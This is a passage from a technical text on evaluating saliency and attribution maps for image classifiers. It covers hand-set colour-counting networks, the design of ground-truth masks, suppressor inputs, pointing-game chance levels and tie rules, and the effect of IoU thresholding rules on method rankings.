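Zhang and colleagues set every weight in their network themselves instead of training it. The network finds the most common colour in an image by counting. Each image has four differently coloured patches, shaped as triangles, squares or circles, on a dark grey background (20, 20, 20). About half of the pixels in each patch, chosen at random, have the background colour. The label is the colour with the most pixels.

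The network is made of rectifiers, written ReLU. For whole numbers x, the first building block is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 if not:

I₍>ᵢ₎(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

Two of these together test whether x equals a particular number N, because N is the only whole number that is greater than N − 1 but not greater than N:

I_N(x) = ReLU(I₍>N−1₎(x) − I₍>N₎(x))

A detector for the colour (R, G, B) applies this test to each of a pixel's three channels:

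C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

For the orange (255, 127, 0), a pixel with exactly that value gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1, and a pixel with the value (255, 127, 1) gives 1 + 1 + 0 − 2 = 0. Later layers add up the detections, so each colour's score is the number of pixels of that colour.

This network has two properties that no trained network has. Adding or removing any coloured pixel changes the output, which Zhang and colleagues call sensitivity. The change is the same size for every pixel of a given colour, which they call symmetry. Every pixel of the square therefore affects the output equally, whether it is in a corner, on an edge or in the interior.

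Zhang and colleagues gave the network several layers of convolutions, in one version with irregular weights, but they accept that it doesn't fully resemble a trained network. Between whole numbers, I_N rises to a peak at N and falls again, so every relevant pixel sits exactly at the peak, where the slope is undefined and the software has to pick a value. A method that uses gradients could therefore do badly on this network and well on trained ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that one failure refutes a claim that a method works on every network of a certain kind, but a pass proves very little.

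A hand-set network can also show how much unfamiliar images distort deletion and insertion tests. Zhang and colleagues added channels that respond to any colour outside the planned set and feed random values into the count. Black pixels trigger these channels, although black looks almost the same as the background. Zhang and colleagues then ranked eight attribution methods by their agreement with the true mask, and again by the deletion test, with black as the replacement colour. The rank correlation between the two orders (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) was 0.61 without the extra channels and 0.47 with them. For the insertion test, which adds pixels to a black image, it fell from 0.42 to 0.02. This is a good reason to train the network on birds with missing parts before removing parts to test it.

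*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) collects networks with hand-set weights for tables of numbers, each limited to one kind of behaviour. Its image tasks, which put shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, have no such networks. They depend on the assumption that a well-trained classifier uses the foreground, which hand-set networks were meant to replace.

### Where the mask ends

Even after the evaluator has established that a network uses the square, the mask could cover the square's outline, its whole area, or its area plus a margin. The choice affects what counts as an error and changes the area fraction f, which is the score expected by chance.

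| Mask for a filled square 20 pixels wide | Pixels | f in a 64 by 64 image |
|---|---|---|
| outline, 1 pixel thick | 76 | 0.019 |
| whole square | 400 | 0.098 |
| whole square plus 3 pixels on every side | 676 | 0.165 |

A margin around the shape counts the pixels just outside it as relevant, because a network may need them to detect the outline. If the network's score adds up "inside pixel minus outside pixel" along the border, both pixels have weights of the same size, and a faithful gradient map puts half of its total on the background. On small shapes, though, a margin can make the mask mostly background. Adding three pixels on every side enlarges a 4 by 4 box from 16 pixels to 100. The margin can also reach into a nearby distractor.

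An outline-only mask makes sense if the evaluator has shown that the interior doesn't matter. They can test this by redrawing the shape with a different interior and comparing the scores. Without such a test, a mask of the whole shape is safer, because it won't penalise a map for highlighting pixels that the network uses.

In the picture-book task of Domeniconi and colleagues, the label depends partly on whether the shape is filled, so the interior of an empty shape is evidence even though it looks like background. Zhou and colleagues count a pixel as potentially relevant if it would differ under any of the labels, and take the union of all such pixels. A filled circle would colour the interior, so the interior also belongs in the mask of an empty circle. If every shape in a dataset is empty, the union contains only the outlines.

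The same definition covers labels that depend on a missing object, as long as that object has a fixed place. Zhou and colleagues imagine a watermark at the top edge of every positive image and at the bottom edge of every negative one. A network can recognise negative images by the empty top edge alone. A mask of just the visible watermark would count that attribution as wrong, so the mask should be the union of both edges. This does not work for objects at random places, such as the boxes in TextBox, because the union is then nearly the whole image and any map would score close to 100%. It is better to leave such images out, as Kim and colleagues do.

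Some methods can't highlight an absence because they give a black background no attribution. Lee and colleagues describe the same problem for a heart rate of 0, which matters a great deal to a prediction about the patient.

### Pixels that count against the class

Zhang and colleagues use a signed mask. To explain the probability of the winning colour, they give pixels of that colour +1, pixels of the other colours −1 and the background 0. This lets them check whether a method can distinguish pixels that raise the probability from pixels that lower it. The signed mask also shows that a mask is only correct for one output.

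In an image with 100 red pixels, 99 blue, 50 green and 40 yellow, the score for red is its pixel count, 100. The blue pixels don't affect this score, so a map of it should leave them at zero. The network's last step is a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total of the exponentials. This gives red a probability of 0.73. Removing one blue pixel raises it to 0.88, while removing one green pixel has no measurable effect. The signs in the mask are correct for the probability, since extra pixels of another colour can never raise red's probability. But the equal sizes are wrong, because the losing colours are symmetric only in their own scores.

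In one network from XAI-Units, some inputs add the same amount to the score of every class, which changes the scores but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lee and colleagues count these inputs as irrelevant because they are interested in the predicted class. A map of a single score that highlighted them would still be correct, so the evaluator has to compute the map and the mask for the same output.

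### Whether suppressors belong in the mask

Suppressors, the inputs that carry no information about the label but help cancel noise, are the most disputed case. In the example from the previous section, the network receives x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d and computes x₁ − x₂, which leaves the signal s. Suppose the label is the sign of s, and s and d are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. The best possible accuracy is then 50% with x₂ alone, 75% with x₁ alone and 100% with both. The Shapley value of x₂ is the average of the accuracy it adds when it comes first (0 points) and when it comes second (25 points). This gives 12.5 points, a quarter of the network's 50-point gain over guessing. For x₁, the average of 25 and 50 gives the other 37.5 points.

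Clark and colleagues leave such pixels out of the mask, and Gjølbye and colleagues call attribution to them false positives. They are thinking of someone who reads the map as information about the world. If x₁ is a diseased area on a scan and x₂ is healthy tissue that the network uses to estimate brightness, a doctor who sees the healthy tissue highlighted may look for disease there. A mask based on association with the label is also practical, since the evaluator can derive it from the drawing program without examining any network.

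Others want the map to describe the network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish a ground truth about how the data arise from a ground truth about how the model behaves, and they choose the second. By that standard, x₂ belongs in the mask. Someone checking the network for faults also needs to know about x₂. If a new scanner makes the brightness of the two areas vary separately, the network will fail, and a map without x₂ won't show why. In a related medical example from XAI-Units, a normal temperature lowers a patient's predicted risk unless the patient has just taken a drug against fever. An explanation that left out the drug would be poor, because the drug changes what the temperature means.

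The suppressor x₂ is independent of the label, but using it raises the accuracy from 75% to 100%. Zhou and colleagues expect attribution to label-independent features to shrink towards zero as accuracy rises, reasoning that relying on such features can only do harm. This holds for their example, a white border on randomly chosen images, but not for suppressors such as x₂.

The mask here is meant to contain the pixels that are relevant to the classifier's output, so it has to include any suppressor that the network uses. No label rule shows where the suppressors are, so the evaluator would have to find them by changing background pixels and measuring the effect on the classifier's output, separately for each network. Independent noise or a flat background makes this search unnecessary. If a task needs a smoother background, the evaluator can still count the shape as relevant and the distant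 background as irrelevant, and exclude a ring around the shape from the evaluation. The ring should be about as wide as the distance over which the noise stays similar.

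## The pointing game: whether the highest pixel falls on the shape

Once the evaluator has a mask that fits the trained network, the simplest check looks at a single pixel. The pointing game takes the highest pixel of the attribution map and counts a hit if it lies in the mask and a miss if it doesn't. The score is

hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the game to test an attribution method, excitation backpropagation, on photographs. The method starts with a total of 1 at the class score and passes it backward. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to their activation times the connection weight, leaving out negative weights. If a unit has three inputs with activations 2, 1 and 4 and weights 1, 3 and −5, the products are 2, 3 and −20, so the first input gets 40%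 of the share, the second 60% and the third nothing. A contrastive version also computes a map for "not this class", by reversing the signs of the last layer's weights, and subtracts it from the original map.

For each class of object in a photograph, Zhang and colleagues computed a map and checked whether its highest pixel lay on an object of that class. They then averaged the hit rates of the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. In a shape task, the evaluator can average the hit rates of the buckets of images in the same way, so that a failure in one small bucket still noticeably lowers the overall score.

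The pointing game needs no threshold and doesn't depend on the scale of the map. Multiplying every value by 1,000 leaves the highest pixel in the same place, so the evaluator can compare methods whose values have different units. The game also doesn't penalise a faithful map when the mask is larger than the region the network uses. If a network recognises a square by one corner, a faithful map has its highest pixel on that corner, which counts as a hit because the mask covers the whole square.

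### Chance level and tolerance

A random map scores about f, the fraction of the image that the mask covers, which is 2.4% for the 10 by 10 box in a 64 by 64 image. If the mask varies in size, the chance level is the average of f over the images.

Zhang and colleagues also counted a hit if the highest pixel fell within 15 pixels of the object. They added this tolerance for one method, class activation mapping (the forerunner of Grad-CAM), whose maps were only 7 cells across at their narrowest. Stretching 7 cells over 224 pixels makes each cell 32 pixels wide, so the centre of a cell that barely touches the object can be 16 pixels away from it. A tolerance of 15 pixels is still a common default for photographs.

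It is far too large for small images. With a tolerance of r pixels, measured in a straight line, the area that counts as a hit for a box of width w is

w² + 4wr + πr²

The three terms are the areas of the box, a strip along each side and a quarter of a disc at each corner. For w = 10 and r = 15 they add up to 100 + 600 + 707 = 1,407 pixels, or 34% of the image, so a random map scores 34% instead of 2.4%. A tolerance zone with square corners would measure 40 by 40 pixels and raise the chance score to 39%. For the 4 by 4 box, the chance score rises from 0.4% to more than 20%.

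These figures apply when the box is at least 15 pixels from every edge. If it sits in a corner, most of the tolerance zone falls outside the image, and chance is about 14%. When boxes are placed at random, the evaluator should therefore compute the enlarged mask for each image and average the areas. A tolerance of 4 pixels is about the same fraction of a 64-pixel image as 15 is of a 224-pixel one, and it keeps chance below 8%. Even a small tolerance can cover part of a nearby distractor, so a map that highlights the distractor may score a hit.

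To see how much of a hit rate is luck, suppose that a method finds the shape on a share s of the images and points at random on the rest. With a chance level c, its expected hit rate is

h = s + (1 − s)c

which gives s = (h − c)/(1 − c). A hit rate of 40% corresponds to s = 38% when chance is 2.4%, but only 9% when chance is 34%.

The chance level can also be higher than the enlarged mask suggests. Methods that multiply by the pixel's value, such as input times gradient, give a black background exactly zero, so their highest pixel nearly always lies on one of the white objects. Suppose the relevant object is the 10 by 10 box, and the distractors are the 4 by 4 box and a letter of 30 white pixels. A map with random values on the white pixels and zeros elsewhere would hit the large box in 100 of 146 cases, so the chance level for these methods on this image is 68%. Photographs have a similar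 problem because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% in one of Zhang and colleagues' tests.

### How many images a hit rate needs

Each image gives a hit or a miss, so the standard error of a hit rate h on n independent images is

√(h(1 − h)/n)

A hit rate of 0.80 on 500 images has a standard error of 0.018 and a 95% interval of about 0.765 to 0.835. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which tests attribution methods on 565 photographs, reports a hit rate of 0.873 with an interval of 0.844 to 0.899. That interval comes from resampling the images, and the standard error formula gives almost the same one.

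Evaluators usually run two methods on the same images, so the difference in hit rates depends only on the images where one method hits and the other misses. Suppose method A hits 400 of 500 images and method B hits 415. If B alone hits 25 images and A alone hits 10, the difference of 15 is about 2.5 times its standard error of √35, or 5.9. If B alone hits 60 and A alone hits 45, the difference is still 15, but the standard error is √105, or 10.2, and the result could easily be luck. The two hit rates alone don't distinguish these cases. Synthetic images are easy to generate, so there is little reason to stop at 500. With 6,400 images, the standard error of a hit rate of 0.80 falls to 0.005.

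### What one pixel leaves out

A map with one bright pixel inside the box and zeros everywhere else gets the same score as a map that fills the box exactly. Zhang and colleagues knew this and didn't want to require coverage. In their pointing game on one set of photographs, the contrastive version of their method scored 85.1% and the plain version 79.3%. They then used the maps to draw a box around the main object in other photographs, counting an error whenever the overlap with the true box was too small. On this test the contrastive version did worse, with 57.0% errors compared with 38.7% for the plain version. The contrastive maps usually highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough for the pointing game but not for drawing a box around the whole object.

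A map can also score well while leaving out a second relevant shape. Under the rule "both boxes present", the mask is the union of the two boxes, so a map that highlights only the large box scores 100%, the same as a map that highlights both. Using a separate mask for each box doesn't help much. Each map has only one highest pixel, so even a perfect map misses at least one box on every image, and the hit rates for the two boxes can't add up to more than 100%.

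The pointing game counts attribution on distractors only if it is the highest in the map. If the highest value on the box is 1.00 and the highest on the letter is 0.99, the map scores a hit, although it marks the letter as almost equally important. Swapping the two values barely changes the map but turns the hit into a miss.

The result can also depend on whether the evaluator uses signed or absolute values. Suppose a map's highest value is 3, on the relevant shape, and its lowest is −5, on an object that counts against the class. The map scores a hit with signed values but a miss with absolute values. The usual gradient map contains only absolute values. For methods that keep the sign, the evaluator has to choose between signed and absolute values before scoring and use the same choice for every method.

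### Ties

In some maps, many pixels tie for the highest value. LIME and KernelSHAP, an approximation of SHAP that also fits a linear model, hide whole patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, and give every pixel in a patch the same value. Maps for vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches before processing it, often have only one value per patch. If the patch with the highest value lies only partly on the shape, the evaluator needs a rule for scoring the map.

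When several pixels tie for the highest value, Quantus, a software toolkit for scoring attribution maps, counts a hit if any of them lies in the mask. This favours maps with large uniform regions. For example, a random map of a 64 by 64 image might be made of 16 cells, each 16 by 16 pixels and constant in value. A randomly placed 10 by 10 box touches 2.2 of these cells on average, which raises the chance level from 2.4% to 14%. A map with the same value everywhere would score 100%. A gradient map can be this uniform if the network's score has levelled off, making all the derivatives zero.

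The alternative is to draw one of the tied pixels at random. The evaluator can skip the draw and use its expected result, which is the share of the tied pixels that lie in the mask. A constant map then scores f, as it should. Taking the first tied pixel in reading order, as many programs do by default, is worse because it always selects a pixel on the upper edge of the tied region.

*Playing the Network Backward* compares these rules on photographs with exact outlines of the objects. The table gives some of its results for one vision transformer. For the last column, the authors averaged each map over 16-by-16-pixel cells before scoring it. LRP-γ is a version of LRP that gives extra weight to positive contributions, and TIBAV is a method designed for transformers.

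| Method | Tied highest pixels (median) | Hit rate, any tied pixel | Hit rate, one random tied pixel | Hit rate on the common grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,031 | 0.961 | 0.833 | 0.903 |
| LIME | 1,104 | 0.897 | 0.693 | 0.786 |
| TIBAV | 256 | 0.878 | 0.784 | 0.878 |
| LRP-γ | 1 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.968 |
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.835 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0.361 | 0.361 | 0.382 |

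Under the Quantus rule, KernelSHAP leads and LIME comes second. When one of the tied pixels is picked at random instead, LRP-γ leads, and KernelSHAP drops to fifth and LIME to twelfth of the sixteen maps compared. The pattern is similar on ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, where KernelSHAP falls from 0.965 to 0.825 and Grad-CAM leads with 0.862. Which method wins can therefore depend on a tie rule that most papers don't mention.

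The common grid treats all methods alike, but only by giving every map large uniform regions. TIBAV's maps for this network already have one value per 16 by 16 pixel patch, and TIBAV scores the same on the grid as under the Quantus rule. This suggests that a cell still counts as a hit if any part of it touches the object. In a shape task with 64 by 64 images, such a grid would raise the chance score to 14% for every method.

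Averaging also removes isolated bright pixels. On VGG-16, another convolutional network, LRP-γ's score rises from 0.692 to 0.908, presumably because its highest pixel was often a stray one beside the object. This correction is fair if the test is meant to measure what a viewer notices, since a stray pixel is easy to miss, but it may not be if the test is meant to measure the map itself.

The authors have a stake in this comparison, since their own methods produce one value per pixel and benefit from both changes. The photographs also don't show which pixels the network used, so a higher hit rate doesn't mean the map is more faithful. Neither point affects the finding about ties, which follows from the arithmetic and would hold for any mask.

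A map of only zeros and ones is the extreme case of this problem, because every highlighted pixel ties for the highest value. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, produce such maps by searching for the region of a given size that best preserves the class score. For the pointing game, they computed maps for four sizes, added them and blurred the sum. The blur tends to move the highest pixel towards the middle of the region. For an empty circle whose mask contains only the outline, this could put the highest pixel in the interior and cause a miss, even if all four maps followed the outline exactly.

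### A score that fell from 100% to 0%

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, used a model simple enough that its saliency map is undisputed. The model classifies handwritten digits by computing a weighted sum of the pixels for each of the ten digits, with most weights at zero. The map shows each pixel's weight times its value, which is exactly what the pixel adds to the score. With a box around the digit as the mask, the hit rate was 100%.

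They then changed the weight of the top left pixel from zero to another value, the same for all ten digits and large enough to give that pixel the highest attribution in every image. All ten scores rose by the same amount, so the model's answers stayed the same. Scores of 5, 3 and 2, for example, might become 15, 13 and 12. Accuracy remained at 79.51%, but the hit rate fell to 0%.

The experiment shows that even an exact map can get the lowest possible score. As in the baseball bat example, this happens because the box marks where the object is, not what the model uses.

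It doesn't prove that the pointing game fails when the mask is right. An evaluator who changed the top left pixel and watched the scores would have found that it matters and added it to the mask, and the hit rate would have returned to 100%. The pixel is also an unusual one. Like the shared inputs in XAI-Units, it leaves the probabilities unchanged, so its attribution should be zero in a map of the probability. And because the corner of these images is always background, the new weight works as a constant added to all scores. (The background must have a value other than zero, or the product of weight and pixel would be zero too.)

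Wang and Wang extend their criticism to every score that compares a map with a mask. The error does go in the same direction for all of these scores, but its size differs. Suppose the digit's pixels have a total attribution of 20, none of them above 1, and the corner pixel gets 1.1. The pointing game goes from a hit to a miss because it considers only the highest pixel, which is now in the corner. Concentration, the share of the total attribution that lies in the mask, only drops from 100% to 95%.

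### Variants

One way to use more of the map is to count every pixel above a threshold. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, credit this version to Gu and colleagues, who had found the original game too forgiving. Each pixel with a value of at least τ is a hit if it lies in the box and a miss if it doesn't. The threshold follows from the share of the positive pixels that the evaluator wants to keep:

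E = (number of pixels with a value of at least τ) / (number of pixels with a positive value)

Iwana and colleagues call E the "energy", although it counts pixels rather than adding up their values. If a map has 200 positive pixels, the evaluator keeps the highest 50 at E = 25%, and if 45 of them lie in the box, the score is 90%. At E = 100%, all 200 count, and if only 80 lie in the box, the score is 40%. Attribution on distractors now lowers the score even if it isn't the highest in the map. Coverage still doesn't matter, since a map with only ten positive pixels, all in the box, would score 100% at every threshold.

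The threshold can change which method scores highest. In a test on 50,000 photographs, Guided Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation) scored higher than Iwana and colleagues' own method when E was below 67%, and lower when E was 67% or more. Their random baseline scored close to zero at every level. Under the printed formula, it should have scored about the fraction of the image that the box covers. That fraction is seldom close to zero in ImageNet photographs, so the computation may have differed from the formula. The similarly named energy-based pointing game does add up the values, which makes it a concentration score.

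The grid version tests for methods that highlight whatever stands out, regardless of the class. If an image contains one conspicuous object, such a method gets a hit even though its map is unrelated to the class score. The evaluator therefore joins four images of different classes in a grid like that of Rao and colleagues and computes a map for each class. A map gets a hit if its highest pixel falls in the cell of its class. Whatever the size of the objects, a method that produces the same map for all four classes gets exactly one hit in four, and a random map gets one in four on average.

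The drawback is a coarser target. In a grid of four 64 by 64 images, a pixel of empty background next to the correct box counts as a hit, just as a pixel on the box does. And unless the evaluator cuts the connections between the cells, a miss doesn't always mean the saliency method is wrong.

If an image has several relevant objects, the evaluator can continue down the ranking until every object has been found. White, Ngan and colleagues (2021) needed a game for several targets in *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* because their synthetic images can have more than one sufficient cause for the same label. Every image contains concentric circles, a large ellipse and a small ellipse. The label is "diseased" if the large ellipse contains a square and either the small ellipse has a thin outline or there is a triangle. An image can have both the thin outline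 and the triangle, and the ordinary game can't be used to tell whether a map shows one or both.

Suppose there are two targets and the three highest regions of a map lie on the first target, a distractor and the second target. The search ends with two hits and one miss, a score of 67%. If a map never highlights the second target, misses accumulate until the search reaches that target by chance. If the evaluator checks single pixels instead of regions, a random map needs about 247 pixels on average to find both the 10 by 10 box and the 4 by 4 box in a 64 by 64 image. Ties matter even more here than in the original game. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, note that such a ranking orders pixels of equal value arbitrarily, and they prefer to add them all at once.

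White and colleagues report that their own method beat others, including LIME and Grad-CAM, by an average of 31% on these images. The game is a valid test only if the network uses every target. If a triangle and an ellipse are both present but the network uses only the triangle, a faithful map loses points for leaving the ellipse dark. As with the birds' beaks and tails, the evaluator first has to remove the objects singly and together to find out which affect the network's score.

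## Intersection over union: how well the thresholded map matches the shape

The pointing game gives full marks to a map with a single bright pixel on the shape. Intersection over union (IoU) also depends on how much of the shape the map covers and how much it highlights elsewhere. Because a map has graded values, the evaluator first has to turn it into a yes-or-no mask by keeping some pixels and dropping the rest. If B is the set of kept pixels and M is the ground-truth mask, the score is

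IoU = |B ∩ M| / |B ∪ M|

Suppose the mask has 100 pixels and the evaluator keeps 150, of which 80 lie in the mask. Together the two sets cover 150 + 100 − 80 = 170 pixels, so the IoU is 80/170, or 0.47. If the evaluator keeps only one pixel and it lies in the mask, the IoU is 0.01.

### Choosing which pixels to keep

The formula doesn't determine B, and evaluators use at least five rules to choose it. A common one keeps every pixel above a fixed share of the map's maximum. *MinMaxCAM* (2021) lists six papers on class activation maps that set this share at 20%. The rule is sensitive to stray pixels. If every pixel in the box has value 1 and one background pixel has value 10, the threshold is 2 and only the background pixel remains.

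Some evaluators first rescale each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. On a signed map, this can lift pixels with no attribution above the threshold. If the values run from −5 to 3, a pixel with no attribution ends up at 0.625, and a threshold of 0.5 keeps the whole empty background. The evaluator should therefore remove the negative values, or take absolute values, before rescaling.

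White and colleagues keep the pixels above the 70th percentile of each map, which is usually the top 30%. In a 64 by 64 image that comes to 1,229 pixels, so the highest possible IoU for a 10 by 10 box is 100/1,229, or 0.08.

Other evaluators tune the threshold. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, choose it on held-out images. Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024), in *REVEX*, a study of attribution methods for video, try values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and use the one with the highest IoU. Tuning on the test images shows what a method could achieve with the best threshold, which a user couldn't find without a mask. It also guarantees every method an IoU of at least the area fraction f, because a threshold of 0 keeps the whole image.

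*Winsor-CAM* (2025) sets the threshold with Otsu's method, which uses only the map's values. The method splits these values into a high group and a low group at the point that maximises the variance between the groups.

Kim and colleagues use top-K thresholding. They blur the map and keep its K highest-valued pixels, where K is the number of pixels in the relevant objects.

These rules can disagree completely about the same map. Take a 64 by 64 image in which the relevant 10 by 10 box has an attribution of 1 everywhere, a distractor letter of 30 pixels has 0.8, and the background has random values between 0 and 0.1. Without any blurring, the scores are:

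| Rule | Pixels kept | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| top-K, with K = 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| threshold tuned on similar maps | 100 | 1.00 |
| 20% of the maximum | 130 | 0.77 |
| Otsu's method | 130 | 0.77 |
| 70th percentile | 1,229 | 0.08 |

If the background values were exactly zero, the 70th percentile would be zero too. Only the 130 pixels of the box and the letter would lie above it, and the last score would rise from 0.08 to 0.77. Methods that multiply by the pixel's value get this advantage automatically on a black background.

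Top-K has the clearest rationale because it matches the number of kept points to the true size of the shape. The score then measures whether a method found the right place, regardless of how much a threshold would keep. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which tests attribution on electrical signals, similarly ties the number of kept points to the true length of the disturbance. Top-K also depends only on the order of the values, so changing their scale, such as by squaring positive values, doesn't change which points it keeps.

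The drawback is that top-K gives the method the true size of the shape. Suppose a map's values fall off smoothly and equally in all directions from the centre of a filled circle. Top-K cuts the map off exactly at the circle's edge, so the IoU is 1. The same map would score 1 for a circle half as wide or twice as wide with the same centre. Someone looking at the map without the mask couldn't tell which of these circles was in the image.

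### What an IoU means under top-K

With top-K, both B and M contain K pixels. Let p be the share of the kept pixels that lie in the mask. The two sets then share pK pixels and together cover K + K − pK, so

IoU = pK / (2K − pK) = p / (2 − p)

| Share p of kept pixels in the mask | IoU |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 |

Evaluators often count an IoU above 0.5 as a success, which requires p above 2/3. Kim and colleagues use this cutoff but call it lenient for synthetic images. It is less lenient for small objects. If the kept pixels form a copy of the 10 by 10 box shifted one pixel right and one down, 81 of the 100 pixels overlap and the IoU is 0.68. The same shift on a 4 by 4 box leaves 9 of 16 pixels overlapping, and the IoU falls to 0.39.

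For a random map, p is about f, so the chance score is about f/(2 − f). That is 1.2% for the 10 by 10 box in a 64 by 64 image and 0.2% for the 4 by 4 box. The chance score approaches 100% as the mask fills the image. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* warns that long disturbances make high scores trivial. The formula gives random values a score of 82% when the mask covers 90% of the signal.

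On a black background, chance can be far above 1.2%, as in the pointing game. If a map has random values on the 146 white pixels of the two boxes and the letter, and zeros elsewhere, top-K keeps 100 of the white pixels. About 68 of these will lie in the large box, which gives an IoU of about 0.52. So a map with no information about which object matters passes the 0.5 mark on average, as long as the evaluator doesn't blur it first. This map of random values on the objects is a better baseline than uniform noise.

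Arras and colleagues use the share p as a score by itself and call it relevance rank accuracy. They prefer it to IoU because a network may use only part of an object, and they don't want to require the map to match the whole object. But when K equals the size of the mask, each score can be calculated from the other for any single image. Both reach 1 only if every pixel of the object ranks above every pixel outside it, though a method can meet this condition with tiny values on the unused part of the object.

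Over many images, mean IoU can rank two methods differently from mean rank accuracy p, because IoU = p/(2 − p) rises more steeply at high values of p. If method A has p = 0.6 on every image, its mean IoU is 0.43. If method B has p = 0.9 on half of the images and 0.2 on the rest, its mean p is lower, at 0.55, but its mean IoU is higher, at 0.46.

Counting the images with an IoU that passes 0.5 makes the average even more sensitive to such differences. A method with an IoU of 0.49 on every image has a pass rate of zero, while one with 0.51 on half of the images and zero on the rest has a pass rate of 50%. Gaya-Morey and colleagues report both the pass rate and the mean, so readers can spot such cases.

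### What the score misses

Thresholding discards the attribution values, as Kim and colleagues show with a made-up map. Object A is relevant and has an attribution of 1 on each pixel, object B is a distractor with 0.8, and the background has 0.001. Top-K keeps 247 pixels, exactly those of A, so the IoU is 1 with A and 0 with B. Both scores would be the same if B had an attribution of 0 or 0.99.

IoU also depends heavily on K. Keeping half or twice as many pixels of this map would lower its IoU with A from 1 to 0.5, even though every pixel in A would still rank above every pixel outside it.

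Kim and colleagues also compute the IoU between the kept pixels and the distractors, to see whether a method highlights the wrong objects. On their trained networks, this IoU stayed low even where the IoU with the relevant objects fell, so they couldn't tell where the attribution had gone. It stayed low partly because the boxes differ in size, which limits how high it can go. If the large box is relevant, K is 100, so even a map that ranks all 16 pixels of a distracting small box first has an IoU of only 16/100, or 0.16, with that box. If the small box is relevant and the large box is the distractor, K is 16 and the limit is again 0.16. A low IoU with distractors is therefore weak evidence that a method ignores them. When a distractor is small, the share of its pixels that are kept would be more informative.

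IoU also penalises faithful maps when the network uses only part of the shape. Suppose a network recognises a filled square, 20 pixels wide, by its outline alone. A faithful map highlights the 76 pixels of the outline and is zero everywhere else. Top-K keeps 400 pixels, so it adds 324 from the zeros. If the evaluator draws these at random, about 26 will fall inside the square, which gives p = 0.26 and an IoU of 0.15. The same map would get an IoU of 1 against a mask of the outline. Blurring before thresholding raises the score by filling in some of the interior, but the evaluator is then scoring the blurred map instead of the original.

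A mask that covers only what the network uses would solve this problem. *Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (2017) partly does this with computer-generated flowers. The classes differ in the colour of one part or, in a harder version, in both the colour and the part that has it. The mask covers only the distinguishing part, so a map isn't penalised for leaving the rest of the flower dark. But a network can recognise a colour from a few pixels, so a faithful map may still cover only a fraction of the mask.

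When several objects are relevant, a map can miss a small one and still get a high IoU by covering a large one. White and colleagues give this as a counterexample to their own use of IoU. Under the rule "both boxes present", the mask has 116 pixels. A map that covers the large box and misses the small one has p = 100/116 and an IoU of 0.76, well above the pass mark. A map that covers the small box and misses the large one gets 0.07. White and colleagues therefore report IoU together with their pointing game for several targets. In a shape task, the evaluator can also list the share of each object's pixels that the map keeps, which for the first map is 100% for the large box and 0% for the small one.

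### Small shapes and coarse maps

Some methods can't produce a map fine enough to outline a small shape. A network that reduces a 224 by 224 image to a 7 by 7 grid has cells of 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose the relevant shape is a 16 by 16 square inside one cell, and the method highlights exactly that cell. The square covers 256 of the cell's 1,024 pixels, so the IoU is 0.25. No other choice of whole cells does better. Top-K keeps only 256 of the 1,024 tied pixels. If the evaluator picks them at random, about 64 will lie on the square, and the IoU drops to about 0.14.

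A larger shape doesn't always solve the problem. A 32 by 32 square has the same area as a cell, but if it is centred where four cells meet, keeping all four gives the highest IoU, which is again 0.25.

Grad-CAM usually stretches the grid smoothly, so its maps have rounded peaks instead of blocks. The limit of 0.25 no longer holds strictly, and the score depends on where the shape is. If only one cell is active, the peak lies at its centre, and a small shape there can score well by luck. If the 16 by 16 square instead fills one quadrant of the cell, only a quarter of the kept pixels will lie on it, and top-K gives an intersection over union of 0.14.

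This limit can distort comparisons between tasks as well as between methods. The network that Kim and colleagues train on simple rules has three convolutional layers, each of which halves the width of the grid, so a 64-pixel image ends up as a grid about 8 cells wide. Their network for complex rules has four such layers and a grid about 4 cells wide. Highlighting whole cells can give an IoU of up to 0.64 for the large box in the first network, but only 0.39 in the second. If the IoU of a Grad-CAM map is lower for complex rules than for simple ones, the coarser grid may account for part of the drop.

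### Rankings that change with the threshold

An unsuitable threshold can make a new method look like an improvement. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) found this for networks that learn to locate objects from image labels alone. Earlier papers had reported that several methods beat plain class activation maps. Two of these methods spread the map over more of the object, which gave better boxes at a fixed threshold, but the best IoU over all thresholds differed much less. The 2020 paper compared five such methods using scores that don't depend on a single threshold. The best of them beat plain class activation maps by only 0.2 percentage points, averaged over three networks and three datasets. All methods also had the same training settings and the same images for tuning, so the threshold explains only part of the missing gains.

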